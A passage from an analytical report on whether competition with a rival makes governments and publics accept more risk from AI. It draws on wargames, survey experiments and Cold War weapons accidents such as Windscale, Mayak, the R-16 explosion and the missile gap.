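The rules may explain much of this, though. Teams had formal conditions for victory, and several often reached advanced AI on the final turn, when a team that waited had no later turn in which to win. Players lost nothing real if the dice went badly. The designers also wrote the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. No team ever delayed, even though the players cared about safety, which suggests that the game's structure strongly encouraged racing.

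Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement. Facilitators sometimes asked each team privately whether it wanted to comply or defect, which probably gave some players the idea of defecting. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from deploying. The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust, and eventually agreed to a treaty with strict verification.

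These conclusions depend heavily on the facilitators' memories. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and the facilitators had designed the game and helped write the paper. The paper lists these biases. The facilitators' memory that no team ever chose to wait is probably more accurate than their memory of how often companies cut corners or treaties failed.

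Behaviour varied more in the RAND exercises, where participants facing the same Chinese programme recommended options ranging from acceleration to an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues report that these recommendations depended partly on whether participants thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. This agrees with the tolerated-risk formula, in which the value of beating a rival affects how much danger a state accepts. The lack of a formal winner may also have left participants freer to consider restraint.

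### Does mentioning China change what the public will accept?

The most direct test of whether a foreign rival weakens support for AI safety rules is to mention China to a random half of survey respondents and ask everyone the same question about the rules. The closest experiments are about weapons, military spending and personal data.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human control. Earlier research had found widespread opposition to them in principle. Horowitz wrote in Duck of Minerva (2016), an international relations blog, that support rises when people read that the weapons are more necessary. One reason given for needing them was a foreign rival. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz told a university audience that people's moral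 qualms disappeared when they heard that America's adversaries were already developing and using the technology.

In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of technological competition with the United States before asking them about privacy. The reminders made people more willing to share their data. Together with Horowitz's results, this suggests that rivalry can weaken objections to a technology in both countries. But neither experiment tested whether people would accept a chance of catastrophe.

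GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 survey experiment, gives a more cautious picture. A message urging heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China barely changed the views of the Americans who read it. Other participants read a warning, with a quotation from Elon Musk, that an arms race could increase the risk of catastrophic war, and their agreement with investing more in military AI fell by 27%. A similar warning quoting Stephen Hawking had little effect, so the Musk result may be partly due to chance or depend on the speaker.

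All the participants, including the comparison group, had first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning, so the nationalist message could have failed because everyone already had the race in mind. The experiment tested the effect of additional arguments on people who had heard about the race, so it cannot show the effect of mentioning China in the first place.

America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, asked the same people for their views before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Afterwards, 33% wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group describes as a 14% increase. The earlier figure was 19% if the group means percentage points, or about 29% if it means a relative increase. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the Chinese threat and how much from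 asking twice with an obvious hint in between.

When pollsters ask people to choose between safety and staying ahead, more people usually choose safety. In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 50% of American voters favoured enforcing safety limits and 23% favoured racing to outpace China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These results conflict with the idea that mentioning China makes the public abandon safety. However, the pollsters mentioned both dangers together, which politicians and companies arguing for speed are less likely to do.

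Many people want their country to lead in AI and also want rules for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10, and that just as many were similarly worried about China leading. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND infers that the worry comes from general views of China. The public's enmity, in the race models' sense of the term, may therefore have little to do with what AI can do, so learning more about the technology might not reduce it.

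GovAI found almost no correlation between wanting to invest more in military AI and wanting to cooperate with China. Fear of China can even increase support for limits. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unrestrained. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They objected to rules that bound only the United States, and would have counted as opponents of safety in a poll that offered only national rules or no rules.

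### From volunteers to governments

The stakes in these studies were tiny. The Haifa students risked losing 32 points, worth 64 cents, and the prize in the online race was £2. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they would also make winning more attractive, so it is unclear whether experiments with small payments overstate or understate how reckless a government would be.

Another limitation is the players' expertise. The organised groups that played *Intelligence Rising* included students, trainees, AI company staff and think tanks, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues list no government group among them. Most players in the role of president were therefore imagining how a president behaves. The finding that American elections often disrupted agreements, while teams playing China acted consistently to reduce risk, may reflect the players' opinions of the two governments more than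 how either country behaves.

In one randomised experiment, American policymakers gave much more support to research proposals with partners in Germany than to proposals with partners in China. This is good evidence that rivalry affects their judgement, though turning down a joint project has much smaller consequences than risking a disaster.

Experiments with students and online volunteers are more useful for ruling out explanations. Whatever their motives, players in the online race accepted a risk they could see at every round, so ignorance and secrecy cannot explain their unsafe moves. Historians rarely have such clear proof that a government knew the danger it was accepting.

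Governments also employ people to think about remote dangers and require several departments to approve a major decision. These procedures could correct an individual's tendency to underrate such dangers, but only if leaders follow them. In the RAND exercises, participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage favoured aggressive responses that the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

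## Accidents in rushed Cold War weapons programmes

Cold War governments developed dangerous technology in competition with a real rival, and several of their programmes had both a tight deadline and a serious accident. An accident is evidence that competition made people accept more risk only if someone in authority knew of the danger and went ahead because waiting would have helped the other side. A tight deadline alone does not establish this, though popular histories often treat it as the cause.

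### The Windscale fire

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947, after the United States had stopped sharing nuclear information. William Penney, who led the work, argued that Britain would lose prestige as a first-class power without one. The plutonium came from two air-cooled reactors, called piles, at Windscale in north-west England. Each was a block of graphite loaded with uranium cartridges. The designers chose air over water cooling because water could have delayed the project by two years, and they feared that the reactor would run out of control if the water stopped.

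The cooling air could also carry burning uranium up the chimneys. When Terence Price, a newly recruited scientist, raised this risk, the chairman of the design committee told him that nobody could filter two tons of air a second, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts. Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Britain's nuclear research laboratory, took the warning seriously and insisted on filters. By then construction of the chimneys was well advanced, so builders had to put the filters at the top. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025), engineers mocked the filters as "Cockcroft's follies".

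The programme gave up other safety margins. The fuel cartridges had aluminium fins that carried away heat, but aluminium also absorbs neutrons, which the reactor needed to run. Lowry (2017), drawing on the historian Lorna Arnold, reports that staff trimmed the fins on site in 1950 because the schedule was tight. The smaller fins helped the reactor work but made the fuel hotter.

The hydrogen bomb brought a second deadline. Sun describes how America's test of March 1954 made Britain's bomb look small and put pressure on Penney's team and Windscale to catch up. They also had to finish before a possible test ban that the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing, which might take effect in 1958. The new bomb needed tritium, so staff at Windscale put lithium-magnesium cartridges, which burn easily, into reactors designed only for plutonium. Technical staff warned about this, and later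 about new cartridges with smaller fins and more fuel, but managers overruled them. After a first production run without trouble, the managers assumed the extra heat was harmless.

The Windscale fire began during maintenance. Graphite in a reactor stores energy that can escape as sudden heat, so operators periodically warmed the core to release it gradually. On 8 October 1957, during one such release, they applied nuclear heating a second time while parts of the core were still getting hotter. Their instruments were in the wrong places to detect the hottest spots. The core caught fire and burned until Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, flooded it with water and switched off the fans.

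Penney's official inquiry concluded that the operators had applied the second heating "too soon and too rapidly" and that a uranium cartridge had probably failed first, though it could not rule out a lithium-magnesium one. Arnold, who studied the secret papers three decades later, found the exact cause still unclear and thought the accident "had become inevitable" before the operators acted. The hydrogen bomb deadline may have led to the fire by making the fuel hotter and more flammable, but nobody has proved this. David Mosey, who worked on safety in the Canadian nuclear industry, instead emphasised poor organisation, which can occur without pressure from a rival. Responsibility for safety was unclear, and the operators' only formal written guidance on the procedure was a memo of less than a hundred words.

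*Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* puts the release at 1,800 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine. The filters are thought to have caught about 95% of the radioactive dust, but much of the iodine escaped. The authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Calculations based on the release suggest about 100 eventual cancer deaths, but *Airborne Radioiodine* reports that long-term studies found no significant increase in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed.

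Neither pile ran again, and in 1960 Britain created an inspectorate to license and regulate nuclear sites. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to publish Penney's report, which remained secret until 1988. IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* notes that Britain was in delicate negotiations with the United States at the time. The government's published summary partly blamed the staff, but Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out* explains that Arnold's book contradicts this verdict.

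Race pressure at Windscale was unusual because Britain was trying to impress an ally as well as deter the Soviet Union, and was hurrying to finish before a possible test ban treaty.

### River dumping and the tank explosion at Mayak

Stalin wanted an atomic bomb as soon as possible after Hiroshima, and put Lavrentii Beria, who also oversaw the police, in charge of the project. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (2004), David Holloway's review of a book by the industry veteran Arkadii Kruglov, reports Kruglov's evidence that this urgency damaged the environment and led to neglect of workers' health. Kruglov never questioned the need to hurry.

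The Soviet Union's first plutonium works, Mayak in the southern Urals, began operating in June 1948. According to *Mayak*, an article in the campaigning newspaper Green Left, officials had decided in July 1947 to release liquid waste into the River Techa. The environmental group Bellona says such disposal relied mainly on dilution. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, estimate that the plant discharged over 100,000 terabecquerels between 1949 and 1956, 98% of it from December 1949 to November 1951.

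About 28,000 people lived along the river, and many drank from it. Nobody warned them, according to *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993). The 1,200 inhabitants of Metlino, seven kilometres downstream, received an average dose of 140 rem, roughly 600 times the normal annual dose from natural sources. A later study of the riverside population found 37 cases of leukaemia, where 14 to 23 would have been expected.

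A survey in the summer of 1951 revealed the contamination. That September, the plant began diverting the waste into nearby Lake Karachay, and later the authorities dammed the river, dug wells and evacuated 7,500 people. But as Standring and colleagues point out, most of the villagers' exposure had already happened. In 1967, after a dry winter and a hot summer, wind blew radioactive dust from the lake's bed over an area where about 41,500 people lived.

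The timing complicates the claim that the race with America caused the dumping. The first Soviet nuclear test was in August 1949, so most of the waste entered the river after the American monopoly had ended. Pressure continued, and the Environment & Society Portal describes Moscow demanding more bombs in less time. But the plant could divert its waste to a lake and keep producing plutonium. If the lake was available from the start, using the river saved little time, and the dumping looks more like indifference to the people downstream than a decision to trade safety for speed.

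Money and secrecy mattered too. Brown's *Empire of Calamity* describes plant leaders rushing to end the American monopoly, but also cutting corners on training and radiation monitoring to save money. Security officials kept workers ignorant of what the materials could do to them. Haste alone doesn't explain why Mayak put waste in the river, because Hanford, the American plutonium works on which it was apparently modelled, stored its most radioactive waste in underground tanks from the beginning, even though it started up during a war. Hanford's early operators did release large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air, partly because they processed fuel before it had decayed for long enough.

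By 1957 Mayak also had storage tanks, each of which held 70 to 80 tons of waste when full, according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). The waste produced heat, so the tanks stood in cooling water. Cochran and colleagues trace the accident to several failures:

- Some monitoring instruments broke, and radiation was too intense for anyone to repair them.
- The tanks rose as liquid evaporated, which broke the seals on the pipes and contaminated the cooling water.
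- The plant lacked the capacity to clean enough of this water, so operators cooled the tanks only periodically.
- Cooling failed in a tank without working instruments, and the waste dried out and reached about 350°C.

On 29 September 1957 the tank exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. About 90% of the radioactive material fell nearby, and the rest, about 74,000 terabecquerels, spread over an area with 270,000 inhabitants. The authorities evacuated about 10,200 people and did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989. The earlier deliberate discharges into the river had released more radioactivity than the cloud that drifted away from the explosion.

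Operators knew they had lost instruments and reduced the cooling. There is less evidence that they expected an explosion, or that a particular deadline stopped them from adding capacity. A similar accident could have happened at a neglected waste store in a country without a rival.

### The R-16 explosion

The Soviet Union needed the R-16 intercontinental missile quickly. According to the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, the existing Soviet missile, the R-7A, took more than 20 hours to prepare, while American missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey could reach the European part of the country. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* cites the rocket designer Boris Chertok as saying that the first launch was due in July 1961 and that work was ahead of schedule. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, then moved the launch to before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of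 the Bolshevik Revolution.

RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that the launch team fuelled the missile on 23 October and found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute, which managers judged acceptable. Everyone not needed for the launch should have left before fuelling, but Nedelin and about 150 others stayed. The general in charge of the test range could not enforce the rule against Nedelin, his superior.

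That evening an electrical fault burst the membranes that kept propellant out of the engine lines. The missile could now stand fuelled for no more than two days. The range commander later recalled that his team had proposed draining it and taking it off the pad, but managers refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance to do this in a nuclear war. The engineers also had no procedure for draining the missile, and they could not have launched it afterwards. Unless they launched it soon, they would lose the missile and probably any chance of meeting the November target.

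On 24 October Nedelin took calls from the Kremlin, possibly from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, about when the missile would launch. After another delay he went to the pad and sat within 20 metres of the missile. Technicians were carrying out several tests at once, and someone reset a switch after the batteries had come on. The second-stage engine ignited above the first stage's fuel tank, with about 250 people nearby.

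The official death toll eventually reached 92, including Nedelin. The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. A government commission found that managers had been overconfident and made decisions without thorough analysis. It blamed a design flaw in the control system that earlier tests had missed, and recommended more tests, better safety measures and a new sequence for launch preparations. It punished nobody and planned to resume testing within weeks. The press reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

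The managers accepted the known dangers of the leak and the crowd, but they didn't know about the electrical flaw. Competition with America made the missile a high priority, though the launch date was chosen for a political anniversary. Delaying the launch until December would hardly have changed the military balance. Letting spectators stay near the missile was the most lethal decision, and it saved almost no time because most of them, including Nedelin, were not helping to prepare it.

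### The submarine K-19

The Soviet Union began building K-19, its first nuclear submarine with ballistic missiles, in 1958 and finished it in 1960. We Are The Mighty's *This cursed Soviet submarine nearly caused a nuclear disaster in the Atlantic* reports that K-19's captain, Nikolai Zateyev, called it unfit for service and blamed the rush to catch up with American submarines for shortcuts in the design. The historian Taylor Downing also thinks construction was too hasty, according to InsideHook's *The USSR’s First Nuclear Submarine Was Actually A Disaster*. 19FortyFive reports that the submarine repeatedly broke down during sea trials and that the navy still sent it on its first mission in 1961.

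On 4 July, one of the submarine's reactors lost its coolant while the vessel was in the North Atlantic. AwesomeStories reports that the reactors had no emergency backup cooling and that a welder had ignored safety procedures when installing the coolant pipes. Crew members entered the reactor compartment and built a replacement cooling system, which saved the submarine. Twenty-two men died of radiation within about two years, seven or eight of them in the first weeks (accounts differ).

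The navy replaced the reactors and returned K-19 to service, and a fire on board killed 28 more men in 1972. Officials kept the 1961 accident secret until 1990. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* quotes the former Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's letter nominating the 1961 crew for the Nobel Peace Prize, in which he suggested that an explosion on board might have looked like an attack and started a world war.

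Haste explains the K-19 accident more simply than it does the other three cases, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the four. Zateyev had good reason to blame the shipyard and the navy, though a bad weld can also happen in a yard that is on schedule. To confirm that haste was the cause, historians would need a document showing that designers or admirals knew that omitting backup cooling was dangerous but did so to save time.

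### Bombers kept in the air

American generals accepted nuclear risks to keep their forces ready as well as to develop weapons faster. In the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles (the "missile gap"), the generals feared that Soviet missiles could destroy their bombers on the ground. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, responded by keeping some of them in the air with hydrogen bombs on board. It began testing this *airborne alert* in 1958 and made it routine in 1961, with about a dozen aircraft in the air at a time.

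Crashes were predictable. Twelve nuclear-armed bombers flying around the clock spend about 105,000 hours a year in the air. At an illustrative rate of one crash per 100,000 hours, about one would crash each year. Commanders were relying on the bombs not to explode in a crash.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber leaked fuel and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. One of the plane's two hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, a weapons safety specialist at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

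Five years later, a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refuelling above Palomares in Spain, and seven airmen died. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy took about 80 days to recover it. In January 1968 a fire broke out in a B-52 near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. One crew member died, the aircraft crashed onto the sea ice, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs went off.

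In 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had proposed ending the flights. By then a radar network could warn of an attack, and the United States had many more missiles that could survive one. Military leaders objected and kept four bombers in the air each day. After the Thule crash, the air force stopped carrying nuclear weapons on these flights.

The danger in this case was well known, and commanders justified it by pointing to what a rival might do. They also had an institutional interest in keeping bombers important as missiles took over, which may explain why they resisted McNamara. They could argue that a small risk of an accident was worth taking to reduce the risk of a Soviet attack. If they were right, the flights lowered the total danger, but the rivalry led them to accept a risk of accidental nuclear explosions that they otherwise had no reason to take.

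### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had misjudged its fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. The tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy.

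The designers expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute almost nothing. But lithium-7 also produces tritium and helium when a fast enough neutron hits it, and the reaction leaves a neutron free to cause others. The bomb therefore had far more tritium than they had calculated. The additional fusion produced more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

Fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo test reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The outcry strengthened calls for a test ban. The people in charge had not accepted the risk of a 15-megaton explosion, because they did not know about it. Haste may be partly why physicists had not studied lithium-7 more closely, but in that case the race led to ignorance of the risk rather than willingness to accept it.

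The commanders knew before the test that the winds had become less favourable, but went ahead. They accepted a risk of fallout, which they underestimated partly because they expected a much smaller explosion.

### Accidents without a race

Accident counts from hurried programmes are weak evidence about the effect of hurry. Suppose 90% of Cold War weapons programmes were hurried and that this had no effect on safety. Four accidents picked at random would then all come from hurried programmes about 66% of the time. Windscale, Mayak, the R-16 and K-19 are even weaker evidence, because writers chose them for having both a deadline and a disaster. A proper test would compare accident rates in hurried and unhurried programmes that used similar technology, including those that had no accidents.

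Unhurried work also produces accidents. In September 1980 a technician at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket that punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II, a missile that had been in service since 1963. The missile exploded several hours later. Like the R-16, the Titan II used propellants that ignite on contact with each other. But the crew had left the site, and although two men later went back in, only one person died. The comparison suggests that clearing people from the area affected the death toll more than whether there was a deadline.

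The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. His leading example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a commercial power station in Pennsylvania. Windscale fits this theory fairly well, since operators misunderstood what was happening inside the core. The R-16 disaster fits less well, because the most important safety rule was simple and the senior officer present ignored it.

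Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). A competing theory holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if leaders give safety priority, build in backups and learn from mistakes. Sagan expected nuclear forces to be a favourable case for the competing theory, but he found many close calls. He also found that officials often hid or reinterpreted them to avoid blame, so the organisations learned little.

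A backup could itself create a new danger. The bomber that crashed near Thule had been watching the base's early-warning radar so that, if commanders lost contact with the base, the crew could tell them whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed into the base, commanders could have lost contact with both at once, which would have looked like an attack.

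Rivalry can still contribute to such accidents, because it encourages governments to keep more weapons ready and to hide information. The villagers along the Techa did not know about the danger because the plant was secret, and it was secret mainly because of the arms race. But this differs from officials weighing a risk and deciding that losing the race would be worse.

### Hurried programmes that kept a safeguard

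American designers made their warheads harder to set off by accident during the same arms race, but they also removed one safety margin. Early atomic bombs had a removable core, which crews could keep apart from the explosives until they needed it. Later weapons had the core sealed inside, which made them ready for immediate use but meant that a crash or fire could set off the explosives with the core already in place.

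A nuclear weapon needs its conventional explosives to compress the core evenly, but an accident will usually set them off at one point first. The laboratories therefore designed weapons to be *one-point safe*. The standard eventually required that if the explosives went off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT should be no more than one in a million.

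In 1955, designers began testing in Nevada whether a weapon could produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosives went off by accident, and some devices failed the test. When the United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961, President Eisenhower let the Los Alamos laboratory continue experiments that released only tiny amounts of nuclear energy, so that it could check weapons for this danger. In the accidents at Palomares and Thule, the conventional explosives in six bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Six cases cannot confirm odds of one in a million, but if each bomb had had an even chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of none in six would have been less than 2%.

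One-point safety required tests and redesign, but the finished weapon was just as ready for war. Commanders were less willing to accept safeguards that might delay a weapon's use. In the 1960s Strategic Air Command resisted putting coded locks on its weapons, partly because a lock might prevent a crew from carrying out an order. The safety-performance tradeoff probably explains much of this difference. One-point safety also made it less dangerous to fly sealed weapons around the world, so the military may have used some of the added safety to increase readiness, as risk compensation would predict.

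The American nuclear submarine programme is a closer comparison with K-19. In 1954 a steam pipe burst on the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, during tests in port. Investigators found the shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe. Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge, had all the suspect piping replaced, which delayed the submarine's first voyage. The delay did not threaten the American lead, since the first Soviet nuclear submarine did not sail under nuclear power until 1958. This agrees with the race models in which a leader far enough ahead can be careful, though Rickover's personality and the navy's procedures may have mattered as much as the lead.

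### Which risks people accepted because of a rival

The cases differ in what the people in charge knew and in how closely their reasons were tied to a rival.

| Case | What they knew beforehand | Why they went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne alert | That armed bombers would sometimes crash | Fear of a surprise Soviet attack, and the bomber force's own interests |
| R-16 | That a leaking missile was surrounded by people | A political anniversary, in a programme meant to match American missiles |
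| Windscale | That staff considered the new fuel dangerous | Standing with the United States and a possible test ban |
| Mayak's river dumping | That the waste was radioactive, but probably not how badly it would harm people | Pressure for plutonium, low spending and secrecy |
| K-19 | That the captain considered the submarine unfit | Apparently, the wish to catch up with American submarines |
| Mayak's tank explosion | That instruments and cooling were inadequate | Lack of capacity, with no clear link to a deadline |
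| Castle Bravo | That the winds had worsened, but not that the yield could be so large | Confidence in a mistaken prediction |

Airborne alert is the only clear case of leaders accepting a known danger because of a rival, and they continued it for two years after the Palomares crash had shown the danger. Windscale and the R-16 are partial cases. Managers overrode warnings in programmes that existed because of international competition, but prestige and politics determined much of the timetable. K-19 might be another partial case if better records confirmed the captain's account.

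Most of these accidents also differed from a shared catastrophe because they mainly harmed the country that took the risk, or its allies. The victims were usually people who had no say in the decision, such as villagers, sailors and technicians. Nedelin, who sat beside the missile, was an exception.

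## Overestimates of a rival's progress

Strategic Air Command kept armed bombers in the air partly because its generals overestimated the Soviet missile force, which hardly existed. American officials had similarly overestimated German physicists' progress toward an atomic bomb in the early 1940s and the Soviet bomber force in the mid-1950s. In the tolerated-risk formula, overestimating a rival lowers w, the state's estimate of its chance of still winning safely if it waits.

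Suppose a government would like to test a system for six more months. It models its rival's finishing time as a bell curve centered on its best guess, with a standard deviation of three months. If its best guess is eight months, it has about a 75% chance of still being first after the tests. With an enmity of 0.5 and a 20% chance that the rival would cause a disaster, it would tolerate about a 15% risk of disaster from skipping the tests. If its best guess is two months, its chance of still being first is only 9%, and it would tolerate a risk of about 55%. A government whose untested system had a 30% chance of causing a disaster would therefore finish the tests if its best guess were eight months, but skip them if it were two.

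Real overestimates of a rival's progress could have led officials to enlarge a programme, hurry a deployment or drop a safeguard. Only the last two necessarily reduce a safety margin, and only historical evidence can show whether real overestimates had that effect.

### The German atomic bomb

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German bomb. Nuclear fission was a German discovery. According to HistoryNet, Germany began uranium research two years before the United States, and after the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material for reactors, Germany quickly rebuilt it. Houghton writes in a dissertation on atomic intelligence that Americans believed the German project was significantly ahead of their own.

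By the end of 1942, however, the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History explains. The Allies learned this through the Alsos mission, a team that followed their armies across Europe to seize German scientists, uranium and documents. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where the physicist Samuel Goudsmit read German researchers' papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Goudsmit, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, notes that this was eight months before the first American test.

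The overestimate helped start the American programme. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, told Newsweek in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail. But the programme didn't stop when the estimate changed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that there was no German bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the weapon against Japan.

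It is harder to show that fear of Germany led the project to give up a safeguard. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller urged the government to delay for more calculations on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they attribute the decision to press on partly to uncertainty about German progress. But the physicists did make the calculations. The hasty fuel processing that released radioactive iodine at Hanford is a clearer example of lost safety, but it began in December 1944, a month after the discovery at Strasbourg, so fear of a German bomb can't be the main reason for it. By then the United States was hurrying to end the war with Japan.

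### The bomber gap

By most accounts, the Soviet air force made 18 new long-range bombers look like 28 at an air show near Moscow in July 1955 by flying ten of them past twice. American analysts combined such sightings with guesses about factory capacity, and by 1956 they were forecasting that the Soviet Union would have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960. It actually had fewer than 200.

In 1956 this mistake led Congress to give the air force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, largely for bombers. That summer the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began photographing Soviet airfields, and the photographs showed far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. The extra aircraft gave Strategic Air Command more bombers to keep on alert, though they did not in themselves make an accident more likely.

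### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. American intelligence agencies then forecast how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy. The table gives their main estimates, which count missiles at first and launchers later.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force in mid-1961 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
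| August 1958 | Up to 500 by 1961 or 1962 | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 in mid-1963 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 200–400 in mid-1964 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 in mid-1963 |
| September 1961, air force dissent | About 50 | About 250 in mid-1963 |

Historians usually count four operational launchers in 1961, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, or six with the two pads at the Tyuratam test range. The February 1960 forecast was therefore at least 23 times too high.

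The June estimate concealed wide disagreement. A memorandum of 6 September 1961, later published by the State Department, reports that views within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, and that 50 to 100 was "probably too high". Two weeks later the agencies issued the revision, which the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. They credited new information, much of which censors have removed. The new information included photographs from the first spy satellites and, according to Gresham in Warfare History Network, reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West. The agencies explained that the low end of their range allowed for only a few launchers, at Tyuratam and perhaps Plesetsk, which was correct.

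U.S. intelligence analysts' biggest mistake was about timing. They concluded in September 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better one. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, which is within the range of 200 to 400 that the CIA had given in a May 1961 briefing. By 1964, though, the United States had several times as many.

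The better missile was the R-16, the type that killed Nedelin in 1960. Both countries were hurrying because they thought they were behind, but only the Soviet Union actually was. The American overestimate may have added to the pressure on Soviet engineers. After Sputnik, the United States offered its allies medium-range missiles as a stopgap until it had enough ICBMs, and those medium-range missiles were among the weapons the R-16 was supposed to match.

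### What the missile gap changed

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up the Minuteman ICBM and the submarine-launched Polaris soon after taking office. Yet his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. According to Gresham, McNamara wanted enough Minuteman missiles to match the Soviet force, while Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, pressed for about 10,000. The United States eventually deployed 1,000, many times the number needed to match the Soviet force in the September estimate. The supposed missile gap made the expansion easier to start but doesn't fully explain it.

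The medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey are the clearest case of a hurried deployment. They stood above ground and took time to prepare for launch, so an enemy could easily destroy them. A commander who feared an attack would therefore have had reason to fire them early.

Airborne alert matters most for safety. The overestimate helps to explain why the flights began, but not why they continued after the estimates were lowered in September 1961. The Goldsboro crash happened in January 1961, while the estimates were still high, but the crashes at Palomares and Thule came more than four years after the revision.

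### Why the estimates were too high

The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes Soviet bases, deployed weapons and military industry as almost invisible to the West. Because of this secrecy, analysts relied heavily on judgments about what Soviet factories could build and what Soviet leaders would want. In September 1961, they still believed those leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable.

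Secrecy alone could have produced underestimates, but the errors tended to be overestimates, partly because of *worst-case planning*, in which officials prepare for the most dangerous possibility the evidence allows. This can be sensible when deciding how many weapons to build, but it misleads when people treat the worst case as the most likely one. Analysts would also have been in much more trouble for missing a real Soviet force than for imagining one that didn't exist.

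Military interests affected the estimates too. The air force, which operated American bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest figures, and aircraft and missile manufacturers gained from the orders that followed. The army and navy, which competed with the air force for money, thought in June 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a few launchers. They were right, although a low estimate also served their interests. Politicians used the gap in elections, when voters could not see the secret evidence that might have contradicted them.

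Finally, the Soviet Union bluffed about its missile strength. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, and U.S. intelligence agencies wrote in September 1961 that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". A weaker state may bluff to deter an attack, but the bluff also gives its rival a reason to build faster and test less, because the rival believes it has less time.

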